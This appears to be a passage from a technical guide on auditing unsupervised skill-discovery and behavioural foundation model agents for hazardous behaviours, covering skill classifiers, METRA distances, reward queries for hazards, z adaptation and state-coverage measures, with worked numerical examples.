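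Random sampling does not solve the problem of dimension. A hazardous region that spans a tenth of the range of every number fills 1% of a two-number space, 0.01% of a four-number space and 10⁻⁶⁴ of a 64-number space. No feasible random sample would hit the region in the 64-number space. Real hazardous regions may be much larger, since many of the 64 numbers might hardly affect the behaviour, but the auditor has to check that by varying them.

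In two dimensions, a grid is better than random sampling at finding compact regions. A grid of 100 evenly spaced points is certain to hit any grid-aligned square that fills 1% of the space, but it can miss a thin strip of the same area that runs between two rows of points. With random sampling, the chance of a hit depends only on the region's area.

### What the skill classifier shows

DIAYN, the 2018 method from *Diversity Is All You Need*, is mostly of historical interest for training agents, but its classifier is convenient for inspecting them. The classifier guesses which skill an agent is using from the states it visits. The auditor runs each skill and tabulates the guesses. If the classifier keeps confusing two skills, they visit much the same states, so the auditor can spend less time on one of them.

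An auditor can also use the classifier's confidence over time to see where the skills diverge. Eysenbach and colleagues started an agent in a hallway that led to a large room. The skills overlapped in the hallway and became distinguishable only after the agent entered the room. A hazard in such a hallway would affect the agent whichever skill z the user chose.

However, the classifier can miss differences between skills because DIAYN deliberately identifies them by states and ignores actions. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot arm holding a cup. If the cup doesn't move, an outside observer can't tell how hard the arm is gripping it. Two skills that differ only in grip force would look like duplicates, although one of them might crack the cup.

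The classifier can also have the opposite problem and separate skills that a person would call identical, which let the Ant earn a high score by twitching. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that neural networks easily pick up minor numerical differences. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows the consequence in a simulated pushing task, where DIAYN's skills moved the gripper around without interacting with the object. So the table of guesses is good for finding duplicates, but it is a poor guide to how much the skills differ in effect.

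An auditor should also ask how often training drew each skill. DIAYN keeps p(z) uniform, but an earlier method, VIC, learns p(z) during training. In the comparison by Eysenbach and colleagues, VIC soon drew only a handful of skills, so the others got little further training. The policy would still accept the values of z for those other skills, but its behaviour could be almost anything.

### Distances in METRA and contrastive successor features

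METRA has no classifier. It learns a function φ that turns each state into a point on a map with as many dimensions as z, and it gives the policy the reward

$$r(s,z,s') = (\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z$$

where s′ is the state after s. The reward is large when the step moves the agent's point in the direction of z. Training could inflate it by stretching the map, so METRA requires one environment step to move the point by at most 1. It follows that

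$$\lVert\phi(s_1)-\phi(s_2)\rVert \;\le\; \min\{d(s_1,s_2),\,d(s_2,s_1)\}$$

where d(s₁, s₂) is the smallest number of steps in which any policy could get from s₁ to s₂. If a hazardous state lies 40 units away on the map, the agent needs at least 40 steps to reach it. The reverse doesn't hold, and two nearby points may be hundreds of steps apart.

Because of the minimum in the formula, permanent damage can look like a tiny movement on the map. Knocking a vase off a shelf might take one step, so the states before and after must lie within 1 unit of each other, even though no number of steps will restore the vase. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the distance may not suit highly asymmetric environments well, and suggest using a one-way distance instead.

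The 40-step guarantee also assumes that training enforces the limit on every step, which it doesn't. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) shows that METRA's training limits only the average squared step length over the transitions in its data. At the optimum, this average equals 1. If 99% of transitions have a squared length of 0.9, the other 1% can average 10.9, which is a length of about 3.3. At 3.3 units per step, the agent could cover 40 units in 13 steps. Training sets no limit for kinds of transitions that never occurred in its data, such as a fall down the stairs. An auditor can measure step lengths on fresh rollouts and report the longest, which at least shows how badly the limit fails in situations like those in training.

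Zheng and colleagues argue that METRA learns its map by doing something very close to maximising a lower bound on mutual information, and that its policy reward adds an exploration term. They used this analysis to build a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), which performed comparably to METRA on six continuous-control tasks. CSF trains φ so that movement on the map matches the z that produced it better than other values of z. An auditor can use the match score much as they would DIAYN's classifier, for example to flag moments when the agent's movement no longer matches its skill. But CSF drops METRA's explicit limit on step length, so an auditor shouldn't read distances on its map as numbers of steps.

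CSF also learns successor features, predictions of the discounted sum of future map movements. In principle, an auditor could use them to forecast where thousands of skills will head from a new starting state, and test the worrying ones first. The forecasts would be least reliable for unfamiliar states, so the auditor would still need to test the rest.

### Searching towards a hazard

Random sampling ignores everything the auditor knows about where the hazard is. METRA offers a shortcut that its designers intended for reaching goals. To head from the current state s to a goal g, set

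$$z = \frac{\phi(g)-\phi(s)}{\lVert\phi(g)-\phi(s)\rVert}$$

An auditor can use a hazardous state as g, such as an image of the robot at the edge of the stairs, then run the resulting skill and its neighbours. Park and colleagues used the rule successfully on five goal-reaching tasks. Rho and colleagues trained a network that picks a skill from a written description of the desired state, so an auditor using their method could type in a description of the hazard. This would work only for differences mentioned in the training descriptions. In one of their experiments, they prompted the language model to describe only the distance between the arm and the object until the object moved.

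Without such a rule, the auditor can still use near misses to guide the search. Suppose z is a compass direction and the hazardous directions form an arc of 0.36°, or 0.1% of the circle. Random sampling needs 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of a hit. Suppose also that the agent's closest distance to the hazard shrinks steadily and symmetrically as z approaches the middle of the arc. The auditor runs 20 directions spaced 18° apart and keeps the one that came closest, which must be within 9° of the middle. Trying one direction 9° away on either side halves the possible error. After six such rounds, each with half the spacing of the last, the error is at most 0.14°, so the auditor has found the arc in 32 runs.

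Directed search loses its advantage over random sampling if near misses don't show where to look next. For example, a backflip may occur in a narrow range of z with ordinary running on both sides. METRA's map can also mislead the search. Its few dimensions capture differences that take many steps to cross, such as position on the floor, so a hazard that develops in two steps may barely show up. It makes sense to use both methods and report them separately, because a hit from directed search proves that a hazardous skill exists, but a failed search doesn't give a confidence level the way 299 clean random runs do.

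### The same skill from another starting state

A METRA skill is roughly a direction of travel, so where it ends depends on where it begins, as with a fixed sequence of moves. For example, the 4 × 4 room from earlier could have a trap in the north-east corner, and a skill could step east twice and then north once. From the south-west corner, the skill ends two cells east and one cell north, outside the trap. From the second column from the west and the second row from the north, it enters the trap on its last step. It enters the trap from 5 of the 15 other cells, but an auditor who tested it only from the south-west corner would have called it safe.

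Theory gives a more general reason to use several starting states. Ji and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, define the set of achievable state occupancies separately for each starting state. A skill that training made distinctive from one starting state need not be distinctive, or harmless, from another.

Varying the starting state multiplies the work, but the auditor doesn't have to try every combination. Suppose 1% of skills are hazardous and each of them causes harm from a third of 15 starting states. Running 299 randomly chosen skills from all 15 states gives a 95% chance of seeing harm, but takes 4,485 rollouts. If the auditor instead draws a new skill and starting state at random for each rollout, 1 in 300 rollouts causes harm on average, and 898 rollouts give the same 95% chance. Running a few skills from every starting state is still worthwhile because it shows which states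 matter.

### What a finite list of skills leaves out

Inspecting every learned skill still covers only a small part of what the agent's body could do. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which policies an ideal mutual-information learner would select.

If there are finitely many states, a policy's occupancy is a list of shares, one per state, that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point. The points that policies can achieve form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides and corners (vertices). A reward that depends on the state corresponds to a direction, and the best policy for it lies as far as possible in that direction. So every reward has at least one optimal vertex, and every vertex is optimal for some reward.

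The mutual information between skills and states equals the average divergence (a measure, in bits, of how much two distributions differ) between each skill's occupancy and the average occupancy of all the skills. Maximising it therefore puts all the probability on policies whose occupancies are as far as possible from the average, and the proof shows that these policies lie at vertices. Each policy is therefore the best possible behaviour for some reward, possibly one that nobody would want maximised.

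All the selected skills must also have the same divergence from the average. Except in special arrangements of the vertices, this limits the number of distinct skills to the number of states, and a larger or continuous z only adds duplicates. The number of vertices can be much higher, up to the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. For the 16-cell room with five actions, the limits are 16 distinct skills and 5¹⁶ (about 150 billion) vertices, though the actual number of vertices is lower because many policies visit the same cells equally often.

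A small example shows how a hazardous behaviour can be missing from the learned skills. An agent chooses one of three actions and ends up in one of three places, the third of which is hazardous.

| Action | Place 1 | Place 2 | Hazardous place | Divergence from the average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.45 bits |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.45 bits |
| C | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.22 bits |

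Using A and B equally often transmits 0.45 bits, but using all three equally often transmits only 0.34, so an ideal learner drops C. The auditor then sees two skills that each enter the hazardous place 10% of the time, although the agent could enter it 30% of the time. Eysenbach and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a learner in a three-state world acquires only two skills.

If the deployed system can only pick a skill from the list and hold it for the whole run, C is unavailable, so its absence from the list does no harm. The list is inadequate if the customer will train the agent further or retrieve behaviour by supplying a reward. It's also inadequate if a controller switches skills during a run, as in Park and colleagues' tests of whether METRA's skills were useful for later tasks. With 24 skills, the number they used in a simulated kitchen, a controller that chooses ten times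 per run has about 6 × 10¹³ possible sequences, and tests that hold z constant cover 24 of them.

The theorem describes an exact optimum in which every skill can use its own parameters. In practice, skills share one network and training ends before reaching the optimum, so some skills may not lie at vertices. Eysenbach and colleagues leave open whether practical methods learn fewer distinct skills than the theory allows.

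### Labelling by people and by models

People can label simple behaviour quickly. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), people sorted an agent's paths in a two-dimensional navigation task into named categories or "irrelevant". They gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, roughly three seconds each. At that speed, labelling 299 skills from five starting states would take about 75 minutes. But the labellers were co-authors who already knew the task, and they saw each path as a single still image, whereas labelling the behaviour of a robot that handles objects would require video.

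The human labels disagreed with the simulated labels 30% of the time, but this isn't a human error rate, because the simulated labels came from a hand-designed reward that didn't always match human judgement. The disagreement is still a reason for auditors to have two people label the same clips and compare their answers before relying on either.

Hussonnois and colleagues also measured the share of labels that went to relevant behaviour during training. When clips were chosen at random, the share was 15% for a four-legged robot and 2% for a hopping one. When a predictor trained on earlier labels helped choose the clips, the share exceeded 50% for all four simulated robots. An auditor could use such a predictor to find more examples of a known hazard. It would not help find kinds of hazard that nobody had labelled yet, so some clips should still be chosen at random. Only those clips can be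 used to estimate how common a hazard is.

Vision-language models, which take images and text, are cheaper than people but did badly in the one detailed test available here. Aktas and colleagues showed two models a grid of 16 snapshots of a robot arm picking up or putting down a kitchen item, and asked them what the robot was doing.

| Action | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | 65.6% | 31.3% |
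| Place | 15.6% | 9.4% |

The models tended to answer "pick" even when the action was "place", although the snapshots were marked to show their order. With eight snapshots, GPT-4.1 did worse on both actions, and its accuracy on "place" fell to 3.1%. The researchers tried several camera angles and reported the best averages, so the figures are, if anything, too high. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, including its own, and the researchers did some manual inspection.

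Picking and placing involve similar snapshots in a different order, and so do many hazards and their harmless counterparts. For example, taking medicine out of a cabinet looks a lot like putting it back. Both models date from 2025 and newer ones may do much better, but an auditor should test how well a model distinguishes such actions on clips with known answers, especially pairs that differ only in order. When the simulator records the position of every object, a few lines of code can distinguish "pick" from "place" without any model.

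Language models can help write such code. Yang and colleagues gave one a description of the cheetah's state variables and asked for a function that detects flipping. The resulting function applied a 90-degree threshold to the body angle, a rule that a person can read and correct. Learned image classifiers are harder to check. In the same paper, a classifier from another method relied on the colour of the ground to tell normal postures from flips, and it gave high scores to bad behaviour it had not seen before.

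### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations, the numbers its hidden layers produce while it runs, whereas the methods so far use only the agent's outward behaviour. In an audit, a probe might predict whether a rollout will enter the hazard set within the next 50 steps, early enough to stop the agent.

There is little evidence that probes work for skill-conditioned policies. The experiments described above judge skills by states, images and rollouts, so they don't measure a probe's accuracy. The policy receives z as an input, so recovering z from the activations gives the auditor no new information. Training a probe also requires examples of rollouts that end in the hazard, which the search has to find first. And a probe could rely on an incidental cue, as the image classifier did with the colour of the ground.

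An auditor who trains a probe should test it on skills and starting states left out of its training, and compare it with a classifier given only the current state and z. If the probe does no better than the classifier, using the activations has not improved the prediction.

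## Directing the agent with test rewards

Finding a rare hazardous skill by sampling can take thousands of runs. With a behavioural foundation model, the auditor can shorten this search by writing a reward for the hazardous outcome and computing a matching z from it. *BFM-Zero* (2025) describes such a model for humanoid robots. The model learned from simulation and unlabelled motion data, and it can track a movement or maximise a given reward.

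### From a reward to a behaviour

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced the best-known method, the forward-backward representation. Training produces two networks. The backward network B turns each state into a short list of numbers, its embedding. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a latent input z, and outputs a list of the same length. Training adjusts both until

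$$F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s')\;\approx\;M^{\pi_z}(s'\mid s,a)$$

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training dataset in state s′. M is the expected discounted number of later visits to s′ if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for z. This stage needs only recorded movements and random values of z.

Once somebody supplies a reward r, the latent input is the average, over the dataset, of the reward at each state times that state's embedding:

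$$z_r=\sum_{s}\rho(s)\,r(s)\,B(s)$$

If we set z to z_r in the first formula, multiply both sides by r(s′) and sum over all states, the left side becomes F(s, a, z_r)ᵀz_r and the right side becomes the expected discounted reward. In each state, the policy picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z_r)ᵀz_r. If training is exact, this policy is optimal for any bounded reward.

For example, suppose an agent at a start state can wait, move to a harmless place or move to a hazardous place, and can't leave either place once it arrives. The embedding has two numbers and the discount factor is 0.9.

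| State | Share of dataset | Embedding | Test reward | Share × reward × embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Harmless place | 40% | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Hazardous place | 10% | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0.1) |

The last column adds up to z = (0, 0.1). An agent that moves to the hazardous place stays there, so the discounted number of visits is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An accurate F for moving there is (0, 100), since 100 × 0.1 = 10 visits, and the action's score is also 100 × 0.1 = 10. Waiting one step first scores 9 and moving to the harmless place scores 0, so the agent moves to the hazardous place immediately. If the reward were on the harmless place instead, z would be (0.4, 0) and the agent would go there.

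### Hazard queries and matched controls

The auditor needs the frozen networks, a simulator, the hazard set and a sample of the training states. Tu, Chiang and colleagues used 10,000 sampled transitions for most of their tests and 50,000 for a humanoid (*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2026). If the developer won't release the dataset, the auditor can estimate z from rewards observed while the agent runs. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues did this in a few episodes on standard simulated bodies (*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, 2025). Bagot, Lefort and Matignon tried a similar method in a small gridworld (*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2026).

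An audit built on this calculation could go as follows.

1. For each hazard, write one reward that is 1 in the hazard set and 0 elsewhere, and another that rises as the agent gets closer.
2. For each hazard, write the same two rewards for a harmless control outcome. The control should be about as far from the starting states as the hazard, and about as rare in the dataset.
3. Compute z for every reward and run the resulting policies from the stated starting states.
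4. Run the same number of rollouts with rewards that customers are likely to write. These stand in for default behaviour.
5. Count how many rollouts reach each outcome under each reward.

If 2 of 500 ordinary rollouts enter the hazard set, but 310 of 500 do under the hazard reward, the auditor has shown that a user can direct the agent into the hazard. If no rollouts enter it under the hazard reward but the control reward usually works, the hazard is probably harder for this agent to reach than the control target. If the control reward also fails, the auditor has learned almost nothing about the hazard, because the query method may not be working.

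It's also worth running each customer reward with and without a penalty for the hazard. *COLLIE* (2026) includes such a penalty in a test of a simulated ant, which it rewards for surviving and moving and docks 20 points for entering an unsafe area. If the hazard rate jumps when the auditor removes the penalty, safe behaviour depends on every customer remembering to include one.

Rewards on single states can't capture every hazard. For example, they can capture "carried an object out of the room where it belongs" only if the state records where the object came from.

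### Why a failed query is weak evidence

The embedding may be unable to represent the reward. Touati and Ollivier note that the model treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. In the three-state example, a reward of 1 for staying at the start gives z = (0, 0), and all three actions tie. If the auditor subtracts 1 from the reward everywhere, z becomes (−0.4, −0.1). Both moves now score −10 and waiting scores 0, so the agent waits. The task is still the same, because subtracting a constant lowers every policy's total by the same amount (provided that rollouts don't end early). The auditor can therefore rerun a failed query with a constant added to or subtracted from the reward, and should distrust the model's translation of rewards into z if the behaviour changes.

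Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, ran a similar check on a forward-backward model in a process with the same three-state layout. The model still hadn't converged to the exact solution after 100,000 training steps. They also proved that when the embedding has fewer dimensions than there are state-action pairs, the errors in predicted value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. All practical models have embeddings this small, and a hazard reward could be one of the rewards with large errors.

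The developer's choice of variables for B can rule out some test rewards. In an experiment with the game Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier trained B on the agent's position alone, which is enough for navigation, but a model trained this way can't represent rewards for speed or contact force. The auditor should ask which variables the developer used to train B.

The query also fails if the hazardous place never appears in the dataset, because the place then contributes nothing to the average and the query returns z = (0, 0). This is quite likely, since developers keep robots away from the stairs to avoid damaging them. The auditor can instead feed the hazardous state to B and use the resulting embedding as z, but B may be inaccurate for a state unlike any in its training data.

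A small embedding also makes nearby states harder to tell apart. With 25 numbers per state, Touati and Ollivier's agent often stopped right next to its goal in a gridworld. If the agent stopped next to a hazard in the same way, an auditor who counts only entries into the hazard set would record the run as clean, so the log should also include the agent's closest approach.

Even when a suitable z exists, the calculation may not find it. Many models compute z by least squares, which minimises the average squared gap between the real reward and the reward reconstructed from the embedding. The forward-backward average is also a least-squares fit, but to a rescaled embedding. Suppose the embedding is a single number, +1 for 90% of the dataset and −1 for the other 10%, and the reward is 0.2 in the common states and 1 in the rare ones. Least squares gives z = 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.08, so the reconstructed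 reward is 0.08 in the common states and −0.08 in the rare ones. This wrongly ranks the common states above the rare ones. If the rare states are the hazard, the hazard query steers the agent away from them.

Tu and colleagues address this with a method called BLS. It starts from the least-squares z and adjusts it to widen the gap between the reconstructed rewards of high-reward and low-reward states, with a penalty for straying too far from the original fit. They tested it on nine simulated maze and manipulation environments with five kinds of embedding, and on 20 control tasks and 45 humanoid tasks. The baselines were:

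- least squares
- ZOL, a correction for forward-backward models from *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026)
- two methods that adapt z through interaction
- an agent trained specifically to reach goals.

Most results average three random seeds.

The most useful results for an auditor are those where changing z in the same frozen network makes a large difference. The first three rows use HILP, a model whose embedding reflects how hard it is to get from one state to another.

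| Test | Success with least squares | Success with another z |
|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, 50-number embedding | 74.3% | 87.7% (BLS) |
| Ant maze, 500-number embedding | 9.2% | 79.6% (BLS) |
| Moving two cubes | 2.8% | 25.6% (BLS) |
| Humanoid target poses | 14.4% | 50.0% (embedding of the target pose) |

An auditor who relied on least squares in the second row would have concluded that the agent could hardly navigate the maze. These gaps are among the largest. Averaged over the nine environments and five embeddings, BLS raised success from 28.7% to 35.1%, and in a few cases it lowered success. It adds about a second of computation per task, so there is little reason not to try both methods. The auditor should then retest the z with the highest hazard rate on fresh rollouts, since the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

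The pretrained model may also have flaws that a better z wouldn't fix. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) traces some poor results to embeddings that collapse during training, making different states hard to tell apart. According to *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), biased value estimates can reduce the policy to imitating its training data.

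### Adapting z through practice

If the computed z fails, the auditor can let the agent practise the hazard in a simulator and adjust z according to the reward it collects. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of doing this. LoLA tries several values of z from the same state and moves towards those that earn more reward than the others. ReLA trains a small extra network to correct the model's predictions of future reward, then uses them to improve z. Neither changes the policy's weights. Since z has only hundreds of numbers and the policy has millions of weights, a behaviour recovered this way was almost certainly in the delivered network already.

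The study covered four models and 64 tasks, 45 of them for a humanoid, with five seeds per experiment. The main baselines started from the same policy and fine-tuned all of its weights with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Adapting z improved performance by 10 to 40% within a few tens of episodes. Fine-tuning all the weights caused a much larger initial drop in performance, and on the humanoid it destroyed the original behaviour within a few steps. An auditor who fine-tuned only briefly could therefore wrongly conclude that the original agent was unable to do the task.

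Sikchi and colleagues searched for z over 3 million training steps, using either the real reward or the model's reconstruction of it. Searching with the real reward consistently produced better policies, which suggests that considerable ability is lost when the model converts the reward into z.

Tu and colleagues got a less encouraging result. In their maze and manipulation tests, 20 episodes of adaptation gave average success rates of 27.7% for LoLA and 20.8% for ReLA, compared with 28.7% for plain least squares. These tasks give reward only at the goal, so an agent that never gets there has nothing to learn from, which may explain the difference. A reward given only inside the hazard set has the same problem, so the auditor should also adapt z with the reward for getting closer to that set. LoLA needs to restart the agent from arbitrary states, which is easy in a simulator but usually impractical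 on a real robot.

### Agents with no reward input

The auditor has to fine-tune a copy of a control-seeking policy on the test reward to find out what it could be made to do, but fine-tuning can also teach the agent something new. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) fine-tunes game-playing agents for 200 million steps after 100 million steps of training without an assigned goal, whereas 20 of the humanoid episodes in the adaptation study total 6,000 steps. A hazard that appears after 200 million steps may come mostly from the fine-tuning. The auditor can check how much the original training contributed by training a fresh network on the same reward for the same number of steps and comparing the two.

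For a skill policy, the auditor can freeze the skills and train a controller to choose among them. Yang and colleagues used a controller that picked a new skill every 50 steps and earned a reward for reaching a goal. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) adds a baseline learner that controls the body directly, without the skills. If the controller reaches a hazard much sooner than this learner, the skills made the hazard easier to reach.

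A controller can also fail because its skills are poor. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the controller trained on one set of skills did badly for this reason. *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) points out that learned skills often lack control over specific variables, and *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) notes that skills with unpredictable effects are hard to chain. If a controller fails to reach the hazard because of its skills, the same body might still reach it with other skills.

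### Capability and default behaviour

| Route | What success shows | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reward query | The delivered network contains the behaviour, and a user who can write rewards can call it up | Whether another z would produce it |
| Adapting z | The network contains the behaviour, but finding it may take practice | Whether a more informative reward or more episodes would find it |
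| Controller over frozen skills | Some sequence of the delivered skills produces the behaviour | Whether a better controller would find such a sequence |
| Fine-tuning a copy | Someone with the weights and this much training can produce the behaviour | Whether more training would produce it |

None of the four routes measures how often the agent enters the hazard when nobody directs it there. In the earlier illustration, the rate was 62% under the hazard reward but 0.4% in ordinary rollouts. The 0.4% figure estimates default behaviour only if the auditor's ordinary rewards resemble the ones customers will write. For a control-seeking policy, the auditor has to measure the default rate on the original network, before any fine-tuning.

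## Measuring which states the agent visits

In the illustration above, 0.4% of ordinary rollouts entered the hazard set. That rate describes only the situations that arose in those rollouts. If all 500 stayed in one half of a warehouse, they provide almost no evidence about hazards in the other half. The auditor therefore needs to measure state coverage, which is how much of the state space the agent visited, under a chosen description of that space.

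### Four measures on one table of counts

The simplest measure divides the state space into cells and reports the share that the agent entered at least once. It does not account for how often the agent entered each cell. Visitation entropy is the entropy of the state occupancy defined earlier, computed over these cells.

Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Behavioral Exploration*, use a measure that depends mostly on the least-visited cells. When there are finitely many states, it is

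$$\text{cov}=\left(\sum_{s}\frac{1}{N(s)+\lambda}\right)^{-1}$$

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and λ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero.

Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, compare a set of exploring policies with every other policy in some class Π. Their measure, L₁-coverage, is

$$\Psi_{\varepsilon}=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p^{\pi}}\left[\frac{p^{\pi}(s)}{p^{\text{mix}}(s)+\varepsilon\,p^{\pi}(s)}\right]$$

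Here p^π(s) is the probability that policy π is in state s at a given step, and p^mix(s) is the same probability when we pick one of the exploring policies at random and run it. (The paper uses state-action pairs, but states alone are enough to illustrate the idea.) The ratio is large for states that π visits often and the exploring policies rarely visit. The measure uses the π with the highest value, so lower values are better. The constant ε caps the value at 1/ε.

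Suppose two agents each make 600 rollouts, and every rollout ends in one of eight cells.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 400 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

If Π contains eight policies, each of which always goes to its own cell, L₁-coverage is 1/(share + ε) for the least-visited cell.

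| Measure | Better score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cells occupied | Higher | 75% | 100% |
| Visitation entropy | Higher | 2.58 bits | 1.60 bits |
| Wagenmaker and colleagues' measure, λ = 1 | Higher | 0.49 | 1.68 |
| L₁-coverage, ε = 0.001 | Lower | 1,000 | 107 |

Agent A ranks first on entropy because agent B spends two thirds of its rollouts in one cell. Agent B ranks first on the other measures because it reached every cell. If cell 8 is hazardous, agent B's log contains five examples of the hazard and agent A's contains none, a difference that the entropy scores don't show. Those five visits make agent B's log more informative, but they also count against its default behaviour.

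Comparisons should use equal numbers of rollouts because both measures depend on how much data is collected. The share of occupied cells can't fall as the agent runs for longer, and the entropy calculated from 100 visits can't exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however many cells there are.

### Measures without cells

When the state consists of continuous variables, nearest-neighbour estimates of entropy avoid the need for cells. The usual form is

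$$\hat H=\frac{d}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\rho_i+c$$

where d is the number of variables, N is the number of recorded states, ρᵢ is the distance from state i to its k-th nearest neighbour, and c depends only on N, k and d. If every distance doubles, the estimate rises by d bits.

The estimate depends on units, so measuring one variable in centimetres instead of metres makes that variable dominate the distances. It also depends on sampling. In a rollout recorded 50 times a second, a state's nearest neighbour is often the state just before it, so the estimate partly reflects how fast the agent moves instead of how widely it roams. Taking one state per rollout avoids this. An agent that stands still produces distances of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the auditor should check how the code handles this case.

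The spread of trajectories compares whole rollouts:

$$D=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(\tau_i,\tau_j)$$

where d(τᵢ, τⱼ) could be the average distance between two rollouts at matching times. This can separate two agents that visit the same cells in a different order, which no count of cells can do. But a high average doesn't require much variety. Suppose 50 rollouts end at one end of a 10-metre corridor and 50 at the other. The average distance between their end points is 5.1 metres. If 100 rollouts end at evenly spaced points along the whole corridor, the average is only 3.4 metres.

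### Higher entropy with fewer states in MountainCar

Amortila and colleagues also found this disagreement between entropy and the number of cells in an experiment with MountainCar, a simulated car at the bottom of a valley. Its engine is too weak to drive straight out, so it has to rock back and forth to build up momentum. The state is the car's position and velocity, which the researchers divided into 12 × 11 = 132 cells.

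The researchers compared their method, L₁-coverage, with uniform exploration and with MaxEnt, a 2019 algorithm that maximises visitation entropy. Both learning methods built a set of 20 policies, one at a time. In L₁-coverage, each new policy received more reward in places that earlier policies had rarely visited. Before rescaling, the reward for an unvisited combination of cell and action was about 100 times the reward for one with a combined occupancy of 1%. MaxEnt used the same network, planner and settings but a different reward. The researchers then estimated each policy's state visits from 100 rollouts of up to 200 steps, all from the same starting state, and repeated the whole experiment ten times.

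The L₁-coverage policies reached about twice as many cells as either alternative and were the only ones to explore both hills. Yet the MaxEnt policies had slightly higher entropy. Amortila and colleagues suggest that entropy may not be the best proxy for exploration.

This is a small test with two state variables and a simulator whose dynamics the researchers treated as known. In their other test, a swinging pendulum with 64 cells, both methods reached every cell and had similar entropy, so the conflict doesn't always appear. Still, the first test shows that a developer who reports high entropy may have an agent that never left the valley. The auditor can easily check this by asking for the table of counts.

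### What L₁-coverage implies about a hazard

Amortila and colleagues designed L₁-coverage so that data from the exploring policies would be good enough to optimise any reward supplied later. One step in their proof is also useful for hazards. For any policy π in the class Π, the probability of being in the hazard set at a given step satisfies

$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(\text{hazard})\;\le\;2\sqrt{\Psi_{\varepsilon}\,\Pr{}^{\text{mix}}(\text{hazard})}+\varepsilon\,\Psi_{\varepsilon}$$

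This comes from setting the function in their inequality to 1 inside the hazard set and 0 outside it. The auditor can estimate the probability on the right-hand side from rollouts of the exploring policies, which gives a bound for policies that nobody has run.

Suppose Ψ is 10, ε is 0.001, and 75,000 rollouts of the exploring policies show no hazard at the chosen step. Then, with 95% confidence, their hazard rate at that step is below 3/75,000, or 0.00004, and no policy in Π has a hazard probability there above 2√(10 × 0.00004) + 0.01, or 5%. Because of the square root, even this modest limit takes many rollouts.

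The weak point is Ψ, because to compute it the auditor has to find the policy that the exploring set covers worst, which is a reinforcement learning problem of its own. Amortila and colleagues call their measured values approximations for this reason, and because they estimated occupancies from a finite number of rollouts. If the search misses the worst policy, Ψ comes out too low and the limit on the hazard is too optimistic.

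### How the description can hide a hazard

All these measures depend on how someone chose to describe the state. If the floor is divided into one-metre cells, a robot that drives past the top of the stairs and one that falls down them may occupy the same cell, which counts as covered either way. Smaller cells help, but their number grows quickly. The simulated ant described earlier has 42 state variables, and splitting each in half gives 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, cells. Researchers therefore tend to count cells for only a few variables, such as the position of the ball, and leave out the rest.

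Features have a similar problem. Wagenmaker and colleagues' general formula describes each state by a list of numbers φ(s), which can come from a neural network, and measures how fully the visited states span the space of such lists:

$$\text{cov}=\frac{1}{\operatorname{tr}\left[\left(\sum_{i}\phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^{\top}+\lambda I\right)^{-1}\right]}$$

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix and I is the identity matrix. The formula treats states with the same features as the same state, and it doesn't necessarily count states with different features separately. Suppose the features are two floor coordinates and the agent visits only (1, 0) and (0, 1), 100 times each. With λ = 1, the coverage is 50.5. The score is high because the two points span the plane, even though the agent has never been to (1, 1), where the hazard might be.

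Wagenmaker and colleagues also have a version that counts only the features that appear in expert demonstrations. This restriction makes sense for their purpose, which is to have a robot try reasonable ways of picking up a cup instead of every possible arm position. In an audit, it would leave most hazards out of the count, because experts don't usually demonstrate failures such as falling down the stairs.

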